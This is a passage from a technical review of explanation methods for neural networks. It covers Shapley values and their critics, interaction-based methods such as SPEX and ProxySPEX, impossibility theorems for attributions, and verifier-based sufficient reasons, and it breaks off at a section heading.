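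Whether the Shapley values are wrong here depends on which question we are asking. Switching off x₈ while the other variables stay on lowers the output by 1, and switching off x₄ instead lowers it by 3. The original ranking is correct for removing a variable from the full input, and the new one is correct for each variable acting alone.

The new rule also has serious drawbacks. Its eight values add up to 32, while the output is 11. It also drops only negative interactions, so it treats the two directions of a score differently. For "not very good", it gives "good" +3.5 when applied to the log odds of a positive verdict. When applied to the log odds of a negative verdict, which are the same numbers with the opposite sign, it gives "good" −1, equivalent to +1 on the positive scale. The Shapley values for "good" in the two cases are 1.5 and −1.5. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the right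 treatment of negative interactions depends on the application, especially when a fall in the output is meaningful.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values can be larger for irrelevant variables, which appear in no minimal rule behind a prediction, than for relevant ones.

### When the narrower question is enough

These criticisms mostly concern questions that Shapley values were not designed to answer. Shapley values divide the difference between two outputs among the variables, splitting each interaction equally among its members. Only one division does this, and it is short enough to read.

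For some models, Shapley values also give a complete description. A generalized additive model adds up a separate curve for each variable, and higher-order versions add terms for pairs or larger sets. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that Shapley values exactly recover the individual curves when the model has no interactions, and that higher-order extensions of Shapley values recover models with interactions up to the chosen order. The result holds for marginal sampling even if the variables are correlated, and for conditional sampling if they are independent. When they ran KernelSHAP on an additive model of travel data, the values lay almost exactly on the model's true curve. The theorem also helps explain why Carmichael and Scheirer found SHAP so accurate on additive neural networks.

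Bordt and von Luxburg do not claim that Shapley values suit every function, and a random forest they trained to predict income relied heavily on high-order interactions. For a short input, users can check for interactions by comparing the SHAP formula with the network's output on every masked copy. If they match exactly, the network has no interactions on those copies and the Shapley values omit nothing. For "not very good", the formula is off by as much as 2 points, on scores that range from −2 to 4. The three Shapley values divide the score correctly, but they poorly predict how it changes when a word is removed.

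## Can interactions be found when the input is long?

Extracting every interaction exactly takes 1,024 network runs for ten variables and about 10^30 for a hundred. At 1,000 runs per second, a hundred variables would take about three billion times the age of the universe. Researchers therefore either explain a small part of a long input or estimate its interactions from a sample of masked copies.

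### Ten words out of a hundred

Studies of AND-OR interactions usually use about ten words or image patches as variables and leave the rest of the input unchanged. In their study of fine-tuned language models, Zhang and colleagues cite newer approximation algorithms as a way to avoid the exponential computation, but their experiments use only a sample of words from each prompt.

The unchanged words still affect the explanation, because their effects merge with those of the chosen words. Suppose we treat only "very" and "good" as variables in "not very good" and never mask "not". The four remaining outputs give a constant of −1, an effect of −1 for "good", and an effect of +1 for "very" and "good" together. In the full explanation, "good" had an effect of +3, and "not" and "good" together had an effect of −4. These two have merged into the new −1. In general, the effect of a set T of chosen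 variables becomes

I′(T) = Σ I(T ∪ L), summed over all subsets L of the frozen variables

The shorter explanation exactly matches the network's output on all four masked copies that contain "not". But it doesn't show that "not" is the reason "good" has a negative effect, so a reader could conclude that the network treats "good" as a negative word.

*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* describes its method as decomposing the inference logic behind a predicted word, but the n in its 2^n masked states counts only the words chosen as variables. If a prompt has 100 words and ten are variables, the match covers 1,024 of the roughly 10^30 possible masked copies, and those 1,024 copies all keep the other 90 words. The explanation therefore accounts for what changes when the ten words are masked, and its constant term includes whatever the other 90 contribute on their own.

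Treating whole sentences as variables would cover the entire text with fewer variables, but it could not separate the effects of words within a sentence.

### Finding a few interactions among many

If almost all interactions are zero, it should be possible to find the others without running the network on every masked copy. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, developed an algorithm for this, the Sparse Möbius Transform. One version repeatedly freezes different variables and uses the merged effects as clues. For "not very good", two rounds give these sums:

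| "Not" always kept | Sum | "Very" always kept | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant + N | −1 | Constant + V | 0 |
| V + NV | 0 | N + NV | −1 |
| G + NG | −1 | G + VG | 4 |
| VG + NVG | 1 | NG + NVG | −4 |

The −4 in the second round comes from a single nonzero interaction, NG. Once the algorithm has identified NG, it can subtract −4 from the first-round sum for G and NG, which leaves +3 for G. Each interaction found this way can help separate others.

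To tell which interaction produced a sum, the algorithm also masks some of the frozen variables, which removes from the sum any interaction that includes one of them. The saving can be very large when there are many variables and few interactions, but there is none with three words, because these extra copies cover the whole table.

For K nonzero interactions among n variables, the number of network runs grows in proportion to Kn. If K and n are both 100, that is 10,000 multiplied by an unspecified constant. A second version handles interactions of at most t variables, and its number of runs grows in proportion to Kt log n. It uses group testing, which Dorfman proposed for screening soldiers for syphilis by pooling their blood samples.

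The theorems assume that all interactions are exactly zero except for some scattered at random, and they hold in the limit of very many variables. A variant allows some noise. Real interactions are probably not scattered at random, since "good", "not good" and "very good" share a word. Kang and colleagues expect such overlaps to make the search easier, because finding one interaction helps locate others, but their theorems do not cover this case.

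Sparsity was also checked directly on three models with about 20 variables, including two BERT language models. A few thousand AND interactions, out of about a million, brought R² close to 1. That is few enough to help a search algorithm, but far too many for a person to read.

### Why noise favors a Fourier basis

The 2024 algorithm fails in practice because AND interactions amplify noise, according to Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*. Their method, also called SPEX, searches for the coefficients of a Fourier transform instead. This is the Walsh expansion mentioned earlier:

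v(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S∩T|) · F(T), summed over all sets T

Each term adds F(T) if an even number of the variables in T are present and subtracts it if the number is odd. For "not very good", the constant is 0.25 and the coefficients are 1.5 for "not", −0.25 for "very", −0.75 for "good", −1 for "not" and "good" together, and 0.25 for "very" and "good" together. The Fourier version needs six numbers where the AND version needs four.

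In return, it is much less sensitive to noise. Suppose each output for a ten-variable input has an independent error of typical size e. A Fourier coefficient is an average of all 1,024 outputs with plus and minus signs, so its typical error is e/32. The AND interaction of all ten variables has a typical error of 32e.

Users who want AND interactions can convert the result:

I(S) = (−2)^(|S|) · Σ F(T), summed over all sets T that contain S

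SPEX keeps only the large estimated coefficients, which removes much of the noise before the conversion. Converting every coefficient would bring that noise back. Even with this filtering, an error of 0.01 in the coefficient of a five-word set becomes an error of 0.32 in the AND interaction of those words. The average squared error in the predicted outputs equals the sum of the squared errors in the Fourier coefficients, so a high R² over all masked copies implies that the Fourier coefficients are accurate overall, but not that the AND interactions are.

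Whether AND effects or Fourier coefficients give a shorter explanation depends on the network. Parity over ten words takes more than a thousand AND effects but only one Fourier coefficient. A single AND of ten words takes 1,024 Fourier coefficients, all of the same size.

### SPEX against LIME and SHAP

SPEX chooses its masked copies so that it can compute sums of Fourier coefficients from the outputs. It then flips selected variables, masking those that were present and restoring those that were masked. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the flipped variables, so the pattern of signs identifies the set. The flips follow an error-correcting code, so the algorithm can identify the set even if noise has reversed some signs.

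At its main setting, SPEX used 16,128 masked copies for the shortest inputs and 43,008 for inputs of about 1,000 to 2,000 variables. For inputs of 14 variables or fewer, running the network on every possible masked copy takes less computation than SPEX.

Kang and colleagues compared SPEX with other methods on a small classifier that scored film reviews and on a three-billion-parameter language model that answered questions from two datasets, HotpotQA and DROP. The table gives the average R² on 10,000 random masks per input. The last column shows the best result from methods that list every interaction up to a fixed order, such as Faith-Shap. A dash means the input was too long for these methods.

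| Task and input length | Masked copies used | SPEX | LIME | SHAP | Best listed interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 16–31 words | 21,504 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 21,504–27,648 | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0.90 |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 31,488–35,328 | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 | – |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | about 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 | – |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 16,128–21,504 | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 | 0.84 |
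| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 21,504–27,648 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 27,648–31,488 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 | – |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 21,504–27,648 | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 39,168–43,008 | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 | – |

Including interactions clearly improves the fit. The gap between SPEX and LIME isn't explained by the extra weight LIME gives to copies near the original, because a linear formula fitted with equal weights scored within 0.02 of LIME in every row. On inputs short enough for the listing methods, SPEX is about as accurate as the best of them, and its main advantage is that it also works on long inputs. But its lead over LIME on reviews shrinks from 0.26 at 32–63 words to 0.12 above 1,000 words, where SPEX leaves 29% of the variance unexplained.

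SHAP's negative scores mean it predicted the outputs worse than a constant would have. The test puts SHAP at a disadvantage because SHAP gives the most weight to copies that keep nearly all or nearly none of the variables, while random masks usually keep about half.

One example tests a SPEX explanation by deleting part of the prompt. The prompt is a version of the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative effects to many words in a final sentence about not having stretched before pulling the lever. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though the sentence should have made the right answer more obvious.

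### Fitting trees first

Tens of thousands of runs take a lot of compute when the model is large. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) produces equally faithful explanations with about a tenth as many. It runs the network on randomly masked copies of the input and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. Gradient-boosted trees are sums of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The method then converts the trees exactly into Fourier coefficients, about 200 of which were enough to preserve the fit.

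The method relies on hierarchy, meaning that when a set of words has a large Fourier coefficient, most of the sets formed by removing one word do too. On 20 inputs from each of two tasks, more than 80% of these smaller sets had large coefficients on average. We would expect this pattern if the networks' outputs were sums of AND effects, because a single AND gives equally large Fourier coefficients to every subset of its words.

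The main comparison used inputs with n = 60 to 512 variables and a budget of 2 to 8 times n log₂ n masked copies, which is 4,096 to 16,384 copies for a 256-word input. ProxySPEX was on average about 15% to 25% more faithful than a linear lasso fit, measured on 1,000 fresh masks per input. SPEX was competitive with the lasso only at the larger budgets.

Trees choose one variable at a time, so they can miss a combination whose members have no effect on their own. Butler and colleagues confirmed this with an artificial function made only of five-variable Fourier terms, on which the trees did poorly. They warn that if the trees fit the network badly, the interactions may not represent the network's reasoning.

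ProxySPEX also reports the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the network. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, propose a correction based on linearity:

interaction in the network = interaction in the trees + interaction in the difference between them

The method, ProxySHAP, calculates the first part exactly and estimates the second from the sampled outputs. The correction makes the estimate exact once the sample includes all 2^n masked copies, whereas a bias can remain without it.

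The correction adds noise. For interactions of order k, with k at least 2, the bound on its variance grows as n^(k−1) divided by the number of samples, where n is the number of variables. With a hundred variables, the bound for triples is a hundred times as large as for pairs. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 variables, or when the number of samples is much larger than n^(k−1). An auditor with a long input will usually have to leave the trees' bias uncorrected.

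Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP estimated Shapley and Banzhaf interactions more accurately than ProxySPEX and a leading regression method, often by orders of magnitude. In many of the tabular tests, the explained model was a set of boosted trees, which may favor a tree-based method, but ProxySHAP was also more accurate on other kinds of model. The comparison measured how close the estimates were to the true interaction indices, not how well they predicted the network's outputs.

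### Images and captions

*Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) explains models such as CLIP, which scores how well a caption matches an image. The explanation is a formula with a constant, an effect for each image patch and each piece of text, and an effect for each pair of these.

CLIP processes the image and the caption separately before comparing them, so running it on 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions gives a million combined outputs, one for each pair. These outputs are not independent, and in the worst case the theorem's bound guarantees only the precision of 500 independent samples. The main experiments used about 2.1 million combined outputs per explanation.

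The probability p that a mask keeps each patch or piece of text is also adjustable. Explanations fitted with p = 0.7 were more faithful when less than half the input was missing, and those fitted with p = 0.3 were more faithful when more than half was missing. As with LIME, an explanation is most faithful on inputs masked like those used to fit it.

A larger version of CLIP has 196 patches and up to 30 pieces of text, which make 25,425 pairs. To shorten the calculation, Baniecki and colleagues suggest keeping the 72 variables with the strongest individual effects, which leaves 2,556 pairs. This filter can discard a variable that matters only in combination with others. Even with these measures, faithfulness fell as the number of variables grew.

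In another test, the researchers combined four images into one and measured whether explanations linked each caption word to the right object. With four objects, Shapley values scored 0.37, where chance is 0.25, and the new method scored up to 0.86. A rival method, exCLIP, scored 0.92 but did poorly when the researchers deleted the inputs it ranked as important. The deletion test is better evidence of faithfulness, because a high matching score shows faithfulness only if the model itself links words to the right objects, and so partly reflects how plausible the explanation is.

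### From every masked copy to most of them

An explanation estimated from sampled masks is a fitted surrogate, like LIME's but with a richer formula, and its guarantee becomes statistical. If its error stays below some limit on 10,000 fresh random masks, we can be 95% confident that it does so on at least 99.97% of masks from the same distribution. With a hundred variables, the remaining 0.03% could include about 4 × 10^26 masked copies of the input.

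As with LIME, the original input could be one of the exceptions, so its error needs a separate check. If random masks keep each word half the time, an AND effect among 20 words is present in about one in a million of them, but it is always present in the full text. An explanation could omit this effect and still have an R² close to 1, even if the effect determined the network's output for the full text.

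Random masks also give little information about small changes to a long text. With 1,000 words, nearly all such masks keep between 450 and 550 of them. Butler and colleagues therefore also started from the full input and removed the words that each method ranked as most influential. Removing the words chosen by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen by the lasso, so its explanations were useful closer to the original too.

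With sampling, the explanation is also no longer provably unique. The full table determines every AND effect, but infinitely many sets of effects exactly fit 40,000 outputs from a table of 10^30. SPEX selects one by assuming that few Fourier coefficients are large, and ProxySPEX also assumes hierarchy. The search therefore depends on sparsity, which only made exact explanations easier to read when inputs were short. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when sparsity doesn't hold. A low R² on fresh masks would reveal many of these failures.

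Shapley values that are exact for a surrogate can therefore still be wrong for the network. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) explains predictions about molecules by fitting a surrogate whose structure follows the molecule's bonds. It then calculates the surrogate's Shapley values exactly, adding no further sampling error. With as few as 50 network runs, the results had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the network's true Shapley values on molecules small enough to check. A lemma bounds the error in the network's Shapley values in terms of the surrogate's error, but on a large molecule researchers can only estimate the surrogate's error from a sample.

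### Networks with readable interactions

Another way to avoid the search is to build a network whose interactions are already visible. *HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) describes a network in which each hidden unit represents an AND among a known set of variables, so masking any variable in the set switches the unit off. The final output is a weighted sum of the units. A single run of the network therefore provides all the unit values needed to calculate exact Shapley values.

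HarsanyiNet classified 99.2% of handwritten digits and 89.3% of small color photographs correctly. An earlier design that also gave exact Shapley values, but allowed only small interactions, reached 40.2% and 20.5%. The errors in HarsanyiNet's Shapley values were around 10^−7, which Chen and colleagues attribute to unavoidable errors in computer arithmetic.

The guarantee applies only to networks built this way, so it cannot help an auditor who has to explain an existing model. It also depends on a built-in baseline of zero. In the image version, the variables are positions in an early feature map, not pixels. To check that version against the true Shapley values, the researchers had to sample 12 variables and leave the others unchanged.

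## What can be guaranteed beyond masked versions of one input?

People often apply an explanation to inputs other than the one it explains. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what a higher income would do, and a doctor may use the explanation's scores for a patient to judge what would change if one symptom improved. Masking rarely answers such questions, because it only switches each variable between its original value and a baseline value. Several theorems prove limits on what common explanations can reveal about other inputs. For small enough networks, however, software can prove some statements about a whole range of inputs.

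### Does the explanation rule anything out?

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) starts from the set of functions the model could be, given what a reader knows before seeing an explanation, for example that the model is a decision tree or a differentiable function. The prediction for an input x₀ narrows this set to the functions that return the same prediction at x₀. The explanation narrows it further, to the functions that would also receive the same explanation.

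An explanation can exclude a few functions without being useful. For example, a decision tree's output changes only in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient of zero at x₀ excludes only the trees that have a step exactly there, which doesn't help anyone predict the output for another input. Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative if it can exclude some pattern of outputs on other inputs. More precisely, if n inputs are drawn at random, there must be a positive probability that some function that fits the prediction has outputs on them that no function fitting both the prediction and the explanation can reproduce.

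This standard is low, since excluding one pattern in a tiny region around x₀ is enough. It also differs from faithfulness, because an explanation that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but uninformative.

Günther and colleagues prove the following results for tables of data:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials | Functions whose gradient is bounded and changes at a limited rate; polynomials of bounded degree and coefficients |
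| SHAP with marginal sampling | Decision trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor with precision between 0% and 100% | Trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor with 100% precision | – | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual: some input in another class | Trees of any depth; all continuous or differentiable functions | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Counterfactual: the nearest input in another class | – | Trees of any depth; all continuous or differentiable functions |

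An anchor is a rule such as "income above 50,000 and no missed payments". Its precision is the share of rule-satisfying inputs that the model puts in the same class as x₀.

A gradient at x₀ cannot rule out any pattern of outputs on a finite sample of other inputs. We can bend any differentiable function g that has the right prediction at x₀ until its slope there matches the explanation, changing g only in the gap between x₀ and the nearest sampled input. The bent function then fits the explanation and has the same outputs as g on the whole sample. This works even if the reader knows that the function stays within a tiny distance of a straight line.

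Such a bend is impossible if the slope can change only slowly. Suppose a function of one variable has a slope of 2 at x₀, and its slope can change by at most 4 per unit of distance. At x₀ + 0.1, the output must then be 0.18 to 0.22 higher than at x₀. A reader can use the gradient to bound nearby outputs in this way only if they know the limit of 4.

A counterfactual for an input x₀ is an input that the model puts in a different class from x₀. Finding one establishes the class of only that input, because a differentiable function can switch back to the original class right beside it. Finding the nearest counterfactual also establishes that every input closer to x₀ has the original class. However, practical methods search heuristically, so they cannot guarantee that the counterfactual they find is the nearest one.

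SHAP values depend on more of the input space. With marginal sampling, they depend on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one value with x₀. A sufficiently deep tree can still put each sampled input in its own tiny box, give it any output, and keep the SHAP values the same. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, so a large sample can leave none for adjusting the SHAP values.

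The negative result holds even for additive models built from deep trees, although SHAP recovers each variable's contribution exactly in such models. The contribution of an income of 40,000 does not determine the contribution of 41,000 if the contribution can jump at any income. Günther and colleagues extend the negative results to any finite number of explanations, provided that anchors do not overlap.

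It is less clear how much these theorems matter for a particular neural network. The class of all differentiable functions includes far more complex functions than a network with a fixed number of neurons and bounded weights can compute. But people who receive an explanation rarely learn of a useful limit on the network's complexity. Günther and colleagues suggest including such a limit with the explanation. Their definition also requires certainty, and they leave open whether many explanations together could make some functions very improbable.

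### The same test for interactions

Günther and colleagues' argument about gradients also applies to interaction-based explanations, though they do not analyze them. A full list of interactions is equivalent to the network's outputs on 2^n masked copies of the input. If the variables are continuous, these copies are isolated points, and a random sample from a smooth distribution will almost surely miss all of them. We can therefore take any differentiable function that fits the prediction and change it near the masked copies so that it matches the network there, without changing its values on the sample. This means the interactions do not rule out any pattern of outputs on the sampled inputs.

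The result is the opposite if we sample from the masked copies, because the interactions determine the model's output on every copy. We can therefore learn from the interactions what the model does when variables are set to their baseline values, but not what it does on a slightly different loan application.

A limit on how fast the network's output can change would extend the guarantee to nearby inputs. For example, if the output can change by at most 10 per unit of distance and a masked copy has a score of −1, every input less than 0.1 away from that copy must also have a negative score.

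### No better than guessing

An applicant may only want to know whether a higher income would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that many attribution methods cannot reliably answer even this question. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

- Completeness (another name for efficiency): the scores add up to the output minus the average output over a baseline distribution.
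- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of single variables, each variable's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the variable can take a continuous range of values around its current one, and that the baseline distribution gives some weight to values outside the range in question. The class of models must also be rich enough to combine any behavior near the input with simple piecewise linear behavior elsewhere. Moderate-sized networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, meet this condition for piecewise linear behavior.

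Suppose someone uses only the attribution scores to test for a certain behavior, such as a falling output. Sensitivity is the probability that the test detects the behavior when it is present, and specificity is the probability that the test reports its absence correctly. Both refer to the worst case over all possible models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 50% for both, so no test of this kind can guarantee a better combination than guessing.

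In a model with one variable, the variable's SHAP value is the output minus the average output. Two such models can both return 0 at the current value, while one output is rising there and the other is falling. We can change each model far from the current value until its average output is −1. The SHAP value is then 1 in both models, so we can't tell from it which output is rising.

Unfavorable cases can be common and simple. Bilodeau and colleagues considered the functions axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the SHAP value at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether explanation methods could find which direction of change would raise the output and detect whether the output was sensitive to a variable. SHAP and integrated gradients were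 close to guessing on both tasks. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

Bilodeau and colleagues find that gradients can reliably detect sensitivity in a small enough neighborhood. This is compatible with Günther and colleagues' result, because how small the neighborhood must be depends on how fast the slope changes, which cannot be determined from a single gradient. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs. To learn what a higher income would do, the applicant needs the model's outputs for higher incomes.

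### No linear formula fits everywhere

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, fit a linear formula to the network. They differ in the neighborhood they use and in how they measure error.

Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any formula of the permitted kind can achieve over the whole input space. Han and colleagues prove that however well an explanation fits one neighborhood, its maximum error in some other neighborhood is at least d. The explanation is a formula of the permitted kind, so its error is at least d on some input, and we can choose a neighborhood that contains this input. The result, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem, holds regardless of the network's structure.

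For linear formulas on the eight copies of "not very good", d is 1.25. A linear formula must give "good" the same effect everywhere, but in the network "good" adds 4 after "very" and subtracts 1 after "not". These effects differ by 5 and involve four rows of the table, so the formula must be wrong by at least 1.25 on one of those rows. The surrogate fitted with equal weights had a largest error of 1.25, so no linear formula has a smaller largest error.

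If the permitted formulas can reproduce the network exactly, d is zero and the theorem imposes no limit. Interactions can do this on the masked copies, because AND effects can express any table of outputs, but not on the original input space. Han and colleagues point out that fitting a formula with on-off variables to a network with continuous inputs is not really function approximation, since the two functions have different inputs.

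### Sufficient reasons

Anchors with 100% precision and nearest counterfactuals are informative because they guarantee the class throughout a region. A sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, does the same. It is a set of variables whose current values guarantee the same class whatever values the other variables take within a stated range.

Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, give an example with three inputs, each between 0 and 4, and two hidden neurons, a and b. We can write their network as

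a = max(0, 2x₁ + x₃)

b = max(0, −x₁ + x₂ − x₃)

score = a − 4b

The network outputs class 1 if the score is zero or higher, and class 2 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 3), a is 5 and b is 0, so the score is 5 and the network outputs class 1.

The values x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3 are a sufficient reason for this choice. They make a equal to 5 and b equal to max(0, x₂ − 4), which is zero because x₂ cannot exceed 4. The score is therefore 5 for every permitted value of x₂. The reason is also minimal, meaning that removing either value would make it insufficient. With only x₁ fixed at 1, the score can be −10, as at (1, 4, 0), and with only x₃ fixed at 3, it can be −1, as at (0, 4, 3).

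The values of x₁ and x₃ aren't the only minimal reason, however. In this network, any two of the three values guarantee class 1. A reader who sees only x₁ and x₃ might wrongly conclude that x₂ is unimportant.

The shorter reason x₁ = 1 does not guarantee class 1 by itself, because the input (1, 4, 0) is in a different class. With a baseline of zero, the four masked copies that keep x₁ are all in class 1, with scores of 2, 2, 5 and 5. None of the masked copies has x₂ above 1, so an interaction-based explanation would match all eight masked scores exactly without revealing the exception.

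A guarantee can hold without fixing any variable at its current value. Kolárik and colleagues note that the condition x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 also guarantees class 1, because b is then always zero. This condition covers a much larger part of the input space than the line on which x₁ is 1 and x₃ is 3.

### How a verifier proves a reason

Larger networks require a program called a verifier. It searches for a counterexample, which is an input that keeps the specified values and stays within the permitted range but gets a different class. If the verifier proves that none exists, the reason is sufficient.

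There are infinitely many inputs, so the verifier calculates bounds that hold for all of them. In the three-variable example, x₂ − 4 lies between −4 and 0, so b must be zero. Bounds generally become looser in deeper networks. If they are too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the problem into cases, such as whether a particular neuron is active, and calculates tighter bounds for each. The number of cases can grow exponentially.

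A simple algorithm finds a minimal reason by fixing every variable at its current value and then freeing the variables one at a time. If the verifier finds that the class could now change, the algorithm fixes the last freed variable again. The order can change which reason it finds. In the example, freeing x₁ first leads to the reason x₂ and x₃, while freeing x₂ first leads to x₁ and x₃.

Variables that are safe to free separately may not be safe to free together. In the example, any one variable can safely change, but no two can. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) solve this problem by adding up the most that each freed variable could contribute to another class's lead, which gives an upper bound on that lead. If the bound is zero or less for every other class, they can free the whole group at once. The bound is sometimes too pessimistic, so the method may keep variables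 it doesn't need, but the variables it keeps are always a sufficient reason.

### Network sizes and running times

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, tested networks with 20 to 230,000 activations (neurons that act nonlinearly). The largest had about 17 million parameters. When a verifier ran out of time on a variable, the standard method kept that variable in the reason. On the two larger networks, it found no counterexamples, so nobody could tell which of the kept variables were necessary.

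They therefore propose sorting variables into three groups: those that the verifier proves can change safely, those for which it finds a counterexample, and those it cannot resolve. When their method tests further variables, it also lets the unresolved ones change, which makes counterexamples easier to find.

In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) look for more general conditions, such as x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4. They speed up the proof by assuming that selected neurons keep the on or off state they have for the explained input, and they add that assumption to the explanation. In their tests, an earlier method of this kind, from *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025), never finished on networks with more than four hidden layers.

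| Method | Network | Average time per explanation | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boumazouza and colleagues | Convolutional network for traffic signs | 7.4 seconds | 322 variables |
| VeriX+, an earlier method | The same network | 185 seconds | 338 variables |
| Standard method, tested by De Palma and colleagues | 24,600 activations, handwritten digits | 45 minutes | 248 pixels |
| Standard method, tested by De Palma and colleagues | 230,000 activations, handwritten digits | 4 hours | 452 pixels |
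| Three-group method of De Palma and colleagues | The same network | 74 minutes | 457 pixels, 207 of them with a counterexample |
| Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues | Up to 14 hidden layers of 50 neurons | Limit of 5 to 15 minutes, with some timeouts | Formulas that can take up megabytes |

These times are not directly comparable because the traffic-sign reasons cover changes of at most 0.01 in each variable, the digit reasons cover changes of up to 0.25, and the experiments ran on different hardware. The averages for the largest network come from only three images.

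The networks are also far smaller than the models most people use. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) acknowledges that verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models. Its method is for networks that process each variable separately and add up the results. The verifier therefore has to check only small networks, and the number of checks grows logarithmically with the number of variables.

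Large explanations are also a problem for readers. A digit image has 784 pixels, so a reason with 452 of them covers more than half the image. Koriche and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people can handle only four or five interacting elements at a time. Their probabilistic linear explanations give up certainty to keep the list short.

A guarantee can be more useful when it targets one particular wrong class. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue that mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is much more dangerous than mistaking it for a no-passing sign. Their method, ViTaX, ranks pixels by how strongly they could push the network toward a chosen wrong class. It then uses binary search to look for the longest list of top-ranked pixels that can all change by a set amount without that class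 overtaking the correct one. Unlike a sufficient reason, which lists variables that must stay the same, this explanation lists sensitive variables that can safely change. The proof covers only the chosen class, so the network might still switch to another one.

### Why the shortest reason is hard to find

A minimal reason can be much longer than the shortest one. Removing any variable from a minimal reason makes it fail, but a different reason might contain far fewer variables.

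Checking one candidate can take exponential time, and finding the shortest reason is harder still. For neural networks, deciding whether a reason of a given size exists is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, according to a review of known results by Koriche and colleagues. Σ₂ᵖ problems involve deciding whether some choice works against every possible response. Here the choice is a set of variables, and the responses are the values the other variables could take.

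Even approximating the smallest reason is hard when reasons need to hold only with a given probability. For neural networks, and even decision trees, it is NP-hard to find a reason whose size is within a factor of n^(1−α) of the smallest, for any positive α. This factor is nearly as large as n when α is small, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee a useful approximation in every case unless P = NP. These are worst-case results, and the problem may be much easier for a particular network.

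### Shapley values and logical relevance

In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva base their objection to Shapley values on logical relevance. A variable is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason.

An irrelevant variable can get a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. This can happen even in a small function of two binary variables, A and B, whose four combinations are equally common.

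| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |

Suppose we explain why the output is exactly 1 when A and B are both 1. A = 1 guarantees this output whatever B is, so the only minimal reason is A. With marginal sampling, the average output is 0.5 when we know neither column, 1 when we know A, 1.5 when we know B, and 1 when we know both. The Shapley value is therefore zero for A (the average of +0.5 and −0.5) and 0.5 for B (the average of +1 and 0). Ranking the columns by Shapley value would put B first, even though it is irrelevant to this output.

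One reply is that the Shapley values are correct for a different purpose, which is to divide the gap between the output of 1 and the average of 0.5. If we don't know A, learning that B is 1 raises the expected output by 1, so B deserves some credit. This is a good defense of the calculation, but not of using it to find the variables that determine the prediction. Günther and colleagues cite Huang and Marques-Silva's work as one of several examples of people drawing unsupported conclusions from an explanation.

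A corrected score can keep Shapley's averaging but change the value function. Let v(S) be 1 if the variables in S are a sufficient reason, and 0 otherwise. In the example, A now gets 1 and B gets 0. An irrelevant variable always gets 0, because any variable that turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one must belong to some minimal sufficient reason within the larger set, so it is relevant.

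The correction discards other information. On the masked copies of "not very good", the word "not" is the only minimal reason for a negative verdict, so it gets a score of 1 while "very" and "good" get 0. The corrected scores no longer show that "good" can raise the model's score. They also take much more work to compute, because a verifier may have to check every subset of the variables.

### Certified stability

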